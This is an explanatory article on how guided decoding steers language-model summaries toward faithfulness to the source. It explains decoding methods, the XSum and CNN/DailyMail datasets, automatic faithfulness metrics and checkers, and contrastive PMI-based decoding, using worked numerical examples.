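# Guided decoding for faithful summaries: how language models are steered towards the source document, and how the gains are measured

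## What is a faithful summary, and how does a model choose its words?

In automatic summarisation, a computer program writes a shorter version of a document. Current systems use language models, which write a summary one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing each one based on the probabilities the model assigns to possible tokens. The summaries usually read well, but some contain names, dates or events that the document does not support, which researchers call hallucination. Guided decoding, or steering, is a group of methods that change the token probabilities during writing, without changing the model itself, so that it chooses words supported by the document more often.

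Unfaithful summaries have persisted through several generations of models. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), annotators found unsupported content in more than 70% of one-sentence news summaries from four systems. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), annotators scored clinical-trial summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on six aspects of faithfulness, from one (a clear violation) to three. The aspect covering unsupported claims had the lowest mean score, 1.55 over 51 annotated pairs. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports a statistically significant gap in faithfulness between human summaries and those of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi.

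### Faithful and factual

Take a short invented news article as the source, meaning the document that the model summarises:

> A bakery in Lyon caught fire on Tuesday night. Firefighters put out the blaze within two hours. The fire injured nobody. The owner, Claire Morel, hopes to reopen in May.

Here are three summaries of it:

- A Lyon bakery caught fire on Tuesday night, without injuries.
- A fire at a Lyon bakery on Tuesday night injured the owner, Claire Morel.
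- A bakery in Lyon, which lies on the Rhône, caught fire on Tuesday night.

A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it, and factual if everything in it is true. The summary without injuries is faithful. The one with an injured owner is unfaithful because it contradicts the article. The one with the river is factual but unfaithful, because the article doesn't mention a river. If the newspaper had the wrong day, a summary that repeated "Tuesday" would be faithful but false.

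Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the two standards into symbols. They wrote them for question answering, where a short reference answer plays the part of the source. With a source $D$ and a summary $S$ that makes claims $c$, and with 1 marking an error, their definitions become:

$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \ \text{ if some } c \text{ in } S \text{ has } D \not\models c$$

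$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \ \text{ if some } c \text{ in } S \text{ has } D \models \neg c, \text{ or is specific and untrue}$$

The expression $D \models c$ means that $D$ gives sufficient evidence for $c$. An addition is a claim that $D$ neither supports nor contradicts ($D \not\models c$ and $D \not\models \neg c$), while a contradiction is a claim whose negation $D$ supports ($D \models \neg c$). A true addition, such as the Rhône, is an error under the faithfulness standard but not under the factual standard. The factual standard here also counts every contradiction of $D$ as an error, which assumes that $D$ is correct.

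Many papers call contradictions intrinsic hallucinations and additions extrinsic ones. Maynez and colleagues instead call a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents material from the source, and extrinsic if it brings in material that the source lacks. A summary that moved the bakery fire to Paris could count as either kind, because it would contradict the article with a word from outside it. Valjakka and colleagues treat contradiction as the standard intrinsic case, whereas Maynez and colleagues classed a similar error, the forename "Nigel" for the politician Zac Goldsmith, as extrinsic. Counts of the two kinds from different papers may therefore not match.

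Paraphrase is not an error under either standard, and neither is anything a reader can infer from the source. Researchers disagree about whether to accept additions that are true but not supported by the source. One BBC article that Maynez and colleagues studied covers a London mayoral race without giving the year of the election, but the journalist's summary and one model's summary both include "2016". Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions when they make a better summary, but over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations they examined were wrong, which is a reason for caution. Faithfulness is also the easier standard to apply during writing, because the program already has the source and needs no other source of facts.

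### From scores to words

At each step the model takes in the source and the summary so far, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has logit $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose that the model has written "On Tuesday night a bakery caught fire in", and that its vocabulary holds only four tokens. (A real one holds tens of thousands.) The numbers are invented:

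| Next token | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3.10 | 0.48 |
| Lyon | 2.69 | 0.32 |
| Marseille | 2.00 | 0.16 |
| London | 0.61 | 0.04 |

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. The logit for Paris is 0.41 higher than the logit for Lyon, so Paris is $e^{0.41}$, or about 1.5, times as likely. The probability of a whole summary is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the source and the tokens before it.

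Decoding turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at every step, so here it outputs "Paris" and never revisits that choice.

Beam search keeps several partial summaries at once. At each step it extends each one with every possible token, multiplies the probabilities (in practice it adds their logarithms), and keeps the best few. With two places in the beam, both "Paris" and "Lyon" survive. Suppose the model then gives a full stop a probability of 0.9 after "Lyon" but only 0.5 after "Paris", because the name of a district often follows "Paris". The sentence ending in Lyon scores 0.32 × 0.9 = 0.288 and the one ending in Paris 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.24, so beam search gets the city right where greedy decoding got it wrong. This is luck, in a sense, because beam search looks for probable text. If the full stop after "Paris" had a probability of 0.7, beam search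 would choose Paris.

Nucleus sampling draws the next token at random from the most likely candidates. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) defines the nucleus as the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold $p$. With $p$ = 0.9, Paris and Lyon together reach only 0.80, so the nucleus also includes Marseille but leaves out London. Dividing each probability by the new total of 0.96 gives Paris a chance of one half, Lyon one third and Marseille one sixth. Lyon is the correct city, so the summary will name the wrong one two times in three.

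Users can also set a temperature, a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution. At 0.5, the probability of Paris rises from 0.48 to 0.64, which makes the choice less random and the error more likely.

Holtzman and colleagues designed nucleus sampling for open-ended writing such as stories, where beam search tends to repeat itself. Given a prompt about unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 Large with a beam of 32 repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Sampling from the full distribution produced nonsense instead, because the thousands of unlikely tokens together have a real chance of being chosen. Repetition is less of a problem in summarisation, where the source limits what can sensibly come next, and beam search has been the usual choice.

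### Why an unsupported word can come out on top

Some of the pull comes from word patterns in the training data. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a Daily Mail headline with a gap: "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?" Even a simple model trained on that newspaper would fill in "cancer" whatever the article contained, because the words so often occur together. What a model learned in training can also override a clear source. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave the model LLaMA a text listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022 and asked how many there were. LLaMA answered "Two", in part because its training data were out of date. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. Paris in the table is a milder case, because the city turns up in more news stories than Lyon does.

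A model's habits from training influence its choice of words most when it is unsure what comes next. *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister, 2022) found that models were more uncertain at the first token of an unsupported passage than at supported tokens. An unsure model could in principle leave the detail out, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and testing teach it to guess. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that leaves answers blank when unsure. The paper also proves that some errors would arise even if the training text had none. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model straight after that training should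 get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. This result concerns facts that a model has to recall, whereas a summariser has the facts in its input, so it explains invented additions better than substitutions such as Paris for Lyon.

Training on summaries is also a cause of unfaithfulness. The model is usually trained on reference summaries, normally written by people, and penalised at each step by $-\log P(w^*)$, where $w^*$ is the next word of the reference. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) uses this loss, averaged over the summary. In the table, if the reference continues with "Lyon", the penalty is $-\ln 0.32$, about 1.14. If the journalist had written "Paris" by mistake, the penalty would be only 0.73, and training would raise the probability of "Paris" further. The loss has no separate term for agreement with the source, so when reference summaries contain facts that their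 articles lack, the model learns to add such facts.

The model's input also differs between training and use. At each step of training, the model receives the earlier words of the reference summary, but in use it receives its own earlier words instead. Once it generates "Paris", that word becomes part of the input for every later token, and a Paris landmark or district may follow. Some researchers think this mismatch makes hallucination worse, but van der Poel and colleagues consider the evidence, which comes from machine translation, tentative.

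### CNN/DailyMail and XSum

Most experiments on steering use two collections of news articles with reference summaries. One of them, CNN/DailyMail, began as a reading test. Hermann and colleagues collected about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail, which both add bullet-point highlights to their stories. They made each question by blanking out a name in a highlight. Other researchers then adapted the collection for summarisation, using each article's highlights as its reference summary. In the version that See and colleagues used, articles average 781 tokens and summaries average 56 tokens, or 3.75 sentences. This version has 287,226 article-summary pairs for training, 13,368 for validation and 11,490 for testing.

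Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built XSum from 226,711 BBC articles published between 2010 and 2017. BBC articles often open with a professionally written sentence that sums up the story. XSum removes this sentence from the article and uses it as the reference summary, which is about 23 words long, while the article is about 430. Any fact that appears only in the opening sentence is therefore missing from the source. Maynez and colleagues' annotators marked unsupported words in roughly three quarters of the XSum references they read.

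A model can do well on CNN/DailyMail, but not on XSum, by staying close to the source's wording. An extractive summary copies passages from the source, while an abstractive one rephrases. Narayan and colleagues found that only 17% of the words in the CNN/DailyMail highlights were absent from the article, against 36% in XSum, although Hermann and colleagues had described the highlights as abstractive. For pairs of adjacent words, the figures were about 54% and 83%. Copying the first few sentences of a Daily Mail article scores 40.7 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with the reference, while copying the first sentence of an XSum article scores 16.3.

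The choice among the ordinary decoding methods already affects faithfulness on these datasets. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, ran the summarisation model BART with all three methods and scored the summaries with FactCC, a program that checks a summary against its source. On CNN/DailyMail, beam search with ten candidates scored 84.2, greedy decoding 69.6 and nucleus sampling 54.1. On XSum, all three scored between 21.0 and 23.5, with greedy decoding slightly ahead, though beam search did best on three other automatic measures there too. Nucleus sampling came last on every measure for both datasets, so it is the weakest of the three baselines for judging a steering method.

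### Steering and its alternatives

Developers have other ways to make summaries more faithful. Retraining changes the model's weights, which takes data and computing power. Prompting changes the request. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), which attributes some unfaithful summaries to alignment training, includes a prompt telling the model to "report ONLY what the document states". Prompting takes little effort, but small changes of wording can alter the result. Correction edits the finished summary, for instance by swapping an unsupported name for one from the source. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) found that a wrong swap turns an unsupported addition into a contradiction, and that the method cannot help when the source contains no right replacement. Steering changes neither the weights nor the request. It acts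 after the model computes its logits and before a token is chosen, so it can keep an unsupported word from being written. It needs access to the model's scores, or at least to several candidate texts.

The methods fall into three families. Contrasting methods, such as the context-aware decoding of Shi and colleagues, compute the token scores with and without the source and favour the tokens that the source makes likelier. If Paris is just as probable with the article removed while Lyon nearly vanishes, Lyon gains. Boosting methods add a bonus to the logits of words that occur in the source, as Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) do in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*. A bonus of 1 for Lyon in the table would lift its probability from 0.32 to 0.56 and cut that of Paris to 0.31. Checking methods, among them two by Wan and colleagues, run a program that scores support in the source, either on several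 complete candidates or on a trial completion of the summary so far, and let its verdict influence the choice. (The term "guided decoding" also has a narrower use: Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, apply it to one category and list contrastive decoding separately.)

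## How is faithfulness measured automatically?

Papers on steering usually report two kinds of automatic score. Reference-based scores compare a model's summary with a reference summary, and source-based scores compare it with the source document. Only source-based scores measure faithfulness directly. A reference-based score measures how closely a summary resembles one written by a journalist, who often knows more than the article contains.

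### Scores based on a reference summary

The standard reference-based score is ROUGE, which counts shared words. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has $\ell$ words, the summary $m$ and the reference $n$, then precision $P$ is $\ell/m$ (the share of the summary that matches) and recall $R$ is $\ell/n$ (the share of the reference that matches). Papers usually report their harmonic mean, called F1:

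$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

Suppose that the reference for the bakery article is "A gas leak caused a fire at a Lyon bakery", which has ten words. The article doesn't mention a gas leak, but the journalist had heard about it from the fire service. Three summaries of eight words each would score as follows:

| Summary | Faithful? | Matching words | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gas leak caused a fire in Lyon | No | 7 | 14/18 = 0.78 |
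| A fire broke out at a Lyon bakery | Yes | 6 | 12/18 = 0.67 |
| A fire broke out at a Paris bakery | No | 5 | 10/18 = 0.56 |

The summary that mentions the gas leak gets the best score, although the article doesn't support the summary's main claim and the summary leaves out the bakery. A summary that moves the fire to Paris loses one matching word, the same as one that says "boulangerie" instead of "bakery".

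References like this one are the norm in XSum. In 76.9% of the 500 that Maynez and colleagues studied, all three annotators marked at least one word as unsupported. Most of the unsupported material was extrinsic (73.1% of references had some), but 7.4% of references misrepresented something in the article. The four models' summaries contained unsupported material about as often (73.1% to 79.3%), though the journalists' additions were presumably true. ROUGE can also give high scores to summaries with plain errors. The summary that described "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" as mayor of London scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1, while the model that wrote it averaged 30.0.

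A more faithful summary may therefore get a lower ROUGE score. When Wan and colleagues steered BART with a checker on XSum, ROUGE-L fell from 37.1 to 35.3, while all four of their source-based scores improved. They attribute the fall partly to unsupported details in the reference summaries. So a small drop in ROUGE on XSum is weak evidence that steering has made the summaries worse.

BERTScore replaces exact matches with similarity of meaning. It uses BERT, a language model that turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on the surrounding words. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, measure how similar two tokens are by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. For precision, the program pairs each token of the summary $S$ with the most similar token of the reference $R$ and averages the similarities.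 For recall, it starts from the tokens of the reference:

$$P_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max_{r \in R} \mathbf{s}^{\top}\mathbf{r} \qquad R_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \max_{s \in S} \mathbf{s}^{\top}\mathbf{r}$$

All the vectors have length 1, so each dot product is a cosine similarity. F1 combines precision and recall as in ROUGE. An optional weighting gives rare words more influence on the score.

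Comparing word vectors, as BERTScore does, helps with paraphrase. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", older word-matching metrics rate "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", which has the right meaning but shares fewer words with the reference. However, similarity of meaning is a poor test of whether a detail is right. "Lyon" and "Paris" are both French cities and fit the same sentences, so their vectors are probably close. In an invented example, seven words of an eight-word summary match at 0.95, and "Paris" matches "Lyon" at 0.85. The precision is then 0.94, compared with 0.95 for a summary with the right city. BERT learned its vectors by predicting hidden words in ordinary text, and BERTScore was not trained to find unsupported claims.

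BERTScore values also tend to cluster near the top of the scale. Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling them with a baseline $b$, the average score of randomly paired sentences, so that a score $x$ becomes $(x-b)/(1-b)$. With a baseline of 0.85, scores of 0.94 and 0.95 become 0.60 and 0.67. Rescaling keeps the summaries in the same order but makes the gap between them about seven times as large. Differences from two papers are therefore comparable only if both report rescaled scores or neither does.

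Maynez and colleagues tested how well these scores agree with human judgements of faithfulness on XSum. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.16 for ROUGE-L and 0.19 for BERTScore computed against the reference.

### BERTScore against the source

BERTScore can measure faithfulness if the summary is compared with the source instead of the reference. Precision suits this purpose better than recall, because everything in a summary should have a match in the source, but most of the source doesn't belong in the summary. Wan and colleagues call this precision score BS-Fact and report it alongside the ordinary BERTScore F1. For BART with beam search, BERTScore F1 was higher on XSum (92.1) than on CNN/DailyMail (88.0), whereas BS-Fact was higher on CNN/DailyMail (94.2) than on XSum (89.5). The CNN/DailyMail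 summaries copy more from the source, which would explain their higher BS-Fact.

Not every paper clearly distinguishes BERTScore against the source from BERTScore against the reference summary. Shi and colleagues use BERTScore precision, which they call BERT-Precision or BERT-P, as a measure of factual consistency. They cite Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), who computed BERTScore against the source article in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, so Shi and colleagues are probably reporting BS-Fact under another name. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *ADACAD*, a paper on a variant of context-aware decoding, call BERT-P a reference-based measure and use it to measure summary quality. If both descriptions are right, a rise in BERT-P means closer agreement with the source in Shi and colleagues' results, but in *ADACAD* it could come from guessing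 details that the journalist added to the reference summary.

### How the checkers work

A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is. Researchers first built programs to recognise entailment between sentences, and many checkers adapt this idea by testing whether the source entails the summary. Maynez and colleagues trained a version of BERT on MultiNLI, a collection of labelled sentence pairs, and used the probability of entailment as a score. The score's correlation with human judgements of faithfulness was 0.43, far higher than ROUGE-L's, even though the model was trained on pairs of single sentences and then applied to whole articles.

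FactCC is another BERT classifier, but its developers made the training examples from CNN/DailyMail articles. They used sentences from the articles as supported claims and created unsupported ones by swapping names, numbers or pronouns, or by adding a negation. For example, this procedure could turn a sentence from the bakery article into the false claim "A bakery in Paris caught fire on Tuesday night". Papers usually report the percentage of summaries that FactCC classifies as supported.

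Dependency arc entailment (DAE) checks smaller units. A parser links the words of a summary in pairs, such as a verb and its object, and DAE estimates whether the source entails each link. In "A fire at a Lyon bakery injured the owner", the link between "Lyon" and "bakery" should pass and the link between "injured" and "owner" should fail. DAE's developers first trained it on automatically generated paraphrases, and later also on errors that people had marked in XSum summaries. Wan and colleagues count a sentence as wrong if any of its links fails, and they report the error rate, so lower is better. With beam search, BART's error rate was 3.3 on CNN/DailyMail and 63.5 on XSum.

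In QuestEval, one model writes questions about the summary, another answers them from the source, and the program compares those answers with the summary's. For the summary with the injured owner, a question might be "Whom did the fire injure?" The answer is "the owner" in the summary but "nobody" in the article, which lowers the score. QuestEval also generates questions from the source and tries to answer them from the summary, so the score depends on how much the summary covers as well as on how faithful it is. Both models were trained on existing question-answering datasets.

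Question-based scores can miss an error when none of the questions cover it. Maynez and colleagues tried a simpler question-based score, which had a correlation of only 0.04 with human judgements of faithfulness. In one example, a model had written that a coal mine in South Yorkshire collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The program generated a question about what type of mine had collapsed. The answer was "coal" in both the summary and the article, so the unsupported summary passed.

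FactKB is a classifier that takes the summary and the source together. Its developers started from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, trained it further on facts from knowledge bases such as Wikidata, and then trained it on human-labelled summaries. Those summaries come from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, the same datasets on which Shi and colleagues use FactKB to measure faithfulness. FactKB may therefore be more accurate on them than on other kinds of document.

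AlignScore deals with long sources by cutting them into chunks. It estimates the probability $a$ that a chunk $D_k$ supports a summary sentence $s$, keeps the highest value for each sentence, and averages over the sentences:

$$\text{AlignScore} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max_k \, a(D_k, s)$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of sentences. Because the score is an average over sentences, a summary can score well despite containing a false one. A summary with three sentences at 0.95 and an invented one at 0.05 still scores 0.73. A true sentence may also score too low if its support is split between two chunks. AlignScore's model was trained on several million examples covering seven language tasks, including entailment, question answering and paraphrase.

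MiniCheck likewise checks a summary sentence by sentence. Its developers trained it mostly on ANLI, a collection of human-written entailment examples, and added a smaller set made with GPT-4, in which checking a claim requires facts from several sentences. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters as comparable to GPT-4o, which is far more expensive to run. Checkers of this sort usually use a threshold to turn a probability into a verdict. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025), for example, trains a small language model to output "1" if the source entails the text and "0" if it doesn't, and treats the text as entailed when the probability of "1" is above 0.5.

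A language-model judge is a general-purpose model prompted to check the summary, with no special training. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) prompts GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to give a reason and to quote the shortest piece of the summary that the article doesn't support, or to answer "none". If the model quotes anything, the whole summary counts as unfaithful. A single invented detail is therefore enough to fail a long summary, though it may barely lower the summary's AlignScore.

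Si and colleagues combine the two approaches in FaithLens, a checker that explains each verdict. They first had a large reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.2, check claims and explain its verdicts. They discarded examples where the verdict disagreed with the existing label and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the rest. They then used reinforcement learning to reward this model for correct verdicts and for explanations that helped a weaker model reach the right verdict.

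A summary that copies the first sentence of the source should score well on most automatic faithfulness checkers, even if it is a poor summary. Maynez and colleagues make this point about entailment-based checkers and recommend also reporting a reference-based score. A high score is also weaker evidence of faithfulness when the steering method used a related checker to choose the summary's words.

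### How well checkers agree with people

Early checkers agreed only weakly with people. Pagnoni and colleagues collected human labels for 2,250 summaries of CNN/DailyMail and XSum articles. Annotators found errors in 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum ones, so a metric could correlate with their labels just by scoring the two datasets differently. After correcting for the dataset and the summarising model, they found a Pearson correlation (another measure that runs up to 1) of 0.27 for BERTScore precision against the source, 0.20 for FactCC and 0.16 for DAE. ROUGE-L was only slightly lower, at 0.13. On part of the same collection, Wan and colleagues measured 0.19 for QuestEval and 0.37 for a weighted combination of QuestEval, FactCC, DAE and BS-Fact.

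FactCC did much better on CNN/DailyMail (0.36) than on XSum (0.07), where summaries often add information from outside the article. It was trained to detect swaps and negations. On CNN/DailyMail, it was also better at catching errors from older summarisers than from pretrained models such as BART. It was almost useless for errors in how sentences connect, such as a wrong cause or order of events, which DAE detected best of the tested scores. These results no longer show what checkers can do, but they still matter for interpreting steering papers that rely on FactCC, DAE or QuestEval.

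Language-model judges are much better, though unevenly so. Si and colleagues compared their verdicts with existing labels on 12 tasks, two of which use summaries from CNN/DailyMail and XSum. A score of 100 would mean perfect agreement:

| Judge | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | Average of 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.3 | 74.9 | 76.1 |
| o3 | 67.8 | 77.2 | 82.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.6 | 73.6 | 82.6 |
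| GPT-4.1 | 74.1 | 73.6 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning | 75.5 | 65.5 | 76.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 86.8 | 76.8 | 84.4 |

Letting DeepSeek-V3.2 reason before it answered added about 11 points on both summarisation tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 87.9 on CNN/DailyMail, 25.6 points more than GPT-4o, so a faithfulness score from a GPT-4o judge is much less reliable than one from its successors. None of the judges in the table reached 80 on XSum. The small FaithLens model had a higher average than GPT-5.2 and o3, which suggests that training on the task can make up for size.

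Raw accuracy can make a judge look better than it is when most of the summaries are faithful. Atasoy and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with little or no reasoning, on two sets of labelled news summaries. On the 1,600 summaries in SummEval, GPT-5 Mini matched the human labels 88.7% of the time and Gemini 86.9%. But only 18.4% of those summaries are labelled unfaithful, so a program that called every summary faithful would score 81.6%. That program would score much lower on QAGS-C, where about half of the 235 summaries are unfaithful. GPT-5 Mini scored 86.0% there and Gemini 87.7%.

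Some of the disagreement comes from errors in the human labels. The two models agreed with each other on 91.5% of QAGS-C and 94.0% of SummEval, more often than they agreed with the labels. Two of the paper's authors then re-judged all 41 disputed cases from QAGS-C and 100 of those from SummEval. Where both models had contradicted the original label, the new verdict matched the models in 71% of the QAGS-C cases and 87% of the SummEval ones. With the revised labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose to 96.2%. GPT-5 Mini gained less, partly because it had missed real errors. In 11 QAGS-C cases, it alone had judged the summary faithful, and the two authors judged all 11 summaries unfaithful.

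However, this procedure favours the models. The re-judges saw the models' reasons before deciding, and when they couldn't agree, the decision went to a vote that included both models' verdicts. They also reviewed only disputed cases, so an error that the models and the original annotators all missed still counted as a success. The true accuracy of the two models may well lie between the original and revised figures.

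Whole-summary labels also don't show how often a judge is wrong about individual sentences. For *Averaging Bias* (2026), a human annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing the judges' verdicts or the existing labels. The most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10.0% to 14.3% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 28.6%. If mistakes on different sentences are independent, a judge with a 10% error rate will misjudge at least one sentence in 41% of five-sentence summaries. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out when scores are averaged over many summaries. But a gain of two or three points from steering is weak evidence unless the test set is large and the judge is equally accurate on steered and unsteered text.

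Checkers have more trouble with unfinished sentences, which matters when they have to check a summary as it is being written. Harary and colleagues cut summaries off at different points and labelled a fragment unsupported if it already contained an error that people had identified. They scored checkers by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged fragments that are unsupported) and recall (the share of unsupported fragments that are flagged). The 770-million-parameter version of MiniCheck scored 72.9 on fragments of summaries that a language model had deliberately altered, but 33.3 on fragments with errors that models had made on their own. This comparison exaggerates how much harder natural errors are to detect, because the altered set has equal numbers of supported and unsupported fragments at each length, which makes a high F1 easier to reach.

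## How does comparing the model with and without the source steer a summary?

A language model can continue a summary without the article in its input, using only the words written so far and what it learned in training. The probabilities it then assigns to the next token form the source-free distribution, which shows which tokens the model would favour whatever the article contained. Contrastive methods compare this distribution with the probabilities the model assigns when the article is included, and favour the tokens that the article makes more likely.

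### Pointwise mutual information

The comparison rests on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. For a source $D$ and a next token $y$, with $y_{<t}$ standing for the summary so far, it is

$$\text{PMI}(y; D) = \log \frac{p(y \mid D, y_{<t})}{p(y \mid y_{<t})}$$

PMI is positive if the source makes the token more likely, negative if it makes the token less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. Take the model that has written "On Tuesday night a bakery caught fire in", and add some invented source-free probabilities:

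| Next token | With the source | Without the source | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Lyon | 0.32 | 0.04 | 2.08 |
| Marseille | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| London | 0.04 | 0.32 | −2.08 |

Paris is the most likely token, but it is just as likely without the article, so its PMI is zero. Lyon is eight times as likely with the article as without it and gets the highest score.

PMI is a poor guide on its own, because it ignores how probable a token is in the first place. In a larger vocabulary, the article might raise the probability of "Claire", the owner's forename, from 0.00001 to 0.001. That gives "Claire" a PMI of 4.6, more than twice that of Lyon, although "a bakery caught fire in Claire" makes no sense. Practical methods therefore combine PMI with the ordinary probability, usually by subtracting only a fraction $\lambda$ of the source-free term:

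$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid D, y_{<t}) - \lambda \log p(y \mid y_{<t})$$

With $\lambda$ = 0.1, Paris still beats Lyon in the table. With $\lambda$ = 0.2, Lyon wins.

*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) used this weighted score for chatbots, which tended to answer "I don't know" to almost anything. That reply is likely after any message, so its PMI is low. The new score raised the number of different word pairs in replies to Twitter messages, divided by the total number of words, from 0.107 to 0.175. But the subtracted term penalises all fluent text, not only dull text, and some replies were ungrammatical. The errors tended to appear late in the sentence, so Li and colleagues applied the penalty only to the first few words.

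They also used Bayes' rule to turn the score around. For a whole summary $S$,

$$\log \frac{p(S \mid D)}{p(S)} = \log \frac{p(D \mid S)}{p(D)}$$

The article is fixed, so the summary with the highest PMI is the one that makes the article easiest to guess. If the article is about a fire at a bakery, a summary that names the bakery and its owner scores higher than "A fire broke out on Tuesday", which fits thousands of articles.

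### Switching to PMI when the model is unsure

Van der Poel and colleagues brought PMI to summarisation in 2022, with a method called conditional PMI decoding, or CPMI. It leaves the model alone at most steps and subtracts the source-free term only when the model is unsure what to write next. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_y p(y \mid D, y_{<t}) \log p(y \mid D, y_{<t})$$

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. It is 1.14 for the four cities in the table, and would be 0.17 if the model gave one city a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. CPMI scores each token by

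$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid D, y_{<t}) - \lambda\, u_t \log p(y \mid y_{<t})$$

where $u_t$ is 1 if the entropy at that step is at least a threshold $\tau$, and 0 otherwise. Beam search then adds up the scores as usual. The source-free probabilities come from a separate language model, which the team trained on XSum articles and summaries.

The threshold is based on van der Poel and colleagues' finding that models are more uncertain at the start of an unsupported passage. They took the 500 XSum reference summaries in which Maynez and colleagues' annotators had marked unsupported words, and computed the entropy at every token for two summarisation models, BART and a smaller one trained only on XSum. For both models, average entropy was high only at the first token of an unsupported passage, and at later tokens it was close to the level for supported tokens. However, journalists wrote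 these summaries, so the test measured how uncertain the models were about journalists' additions, not about the models' own errors.

Later work found the same pattern in text that models wrote themselves. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) measured how well entropy separates unsupported tokens from supported ones in annotated answers and summaries by three Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, entropy scored close to 0.8 for the first token of an unsupported passage and barely above 0.5 for the tokens after it. A method that acts on entropy therefore has a good chance to intervene only at the first token.

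Unsupported words tend to come in runs. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, calculated from the same collection that a word is unsupported 90.2% of the time when the previous word is unsupported, and 0.6% of the time otherwise. Some of this difference arises because annotators mark whole phrases. But once a model has written "injured", it has to name somebody, so stopping the first wrong word may prevent several others.

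A threshold on entropy will miss errors that the model makes with confidence. *HACK* (2025) found that when models gave wrong answers despite having the right knowledge, 9% to 43% of those answers came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure. Correct text will also trigger the threshold. In *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025), the average normalised entropy was 0.36 for wrong answers and 0.29 for correct ones, and the two groups overlapped heavily. Both studies used questions with right and wrong answers, so the proportions may differ for summaries.

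CPMI had little effect on the summaries' overall scores. Van der Poel and colleagues compared it with ordinary beam search on XSum, using FactCC and a score they call FACTScore, which relies on a program that labels each token as supported or unsupported:

| Model | Decoding | FACTScore | FactCC | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | Beam search | 0.155 | 0.221 | 0.252 |
| Smaller model | CPMI | 0.167 | 0.193 | 0.249 |
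| BART | Beam search | 0.126 | 0.232 | 0.372 |
| BART | CPMI | 0.128 | 0.227 | 0.372 |

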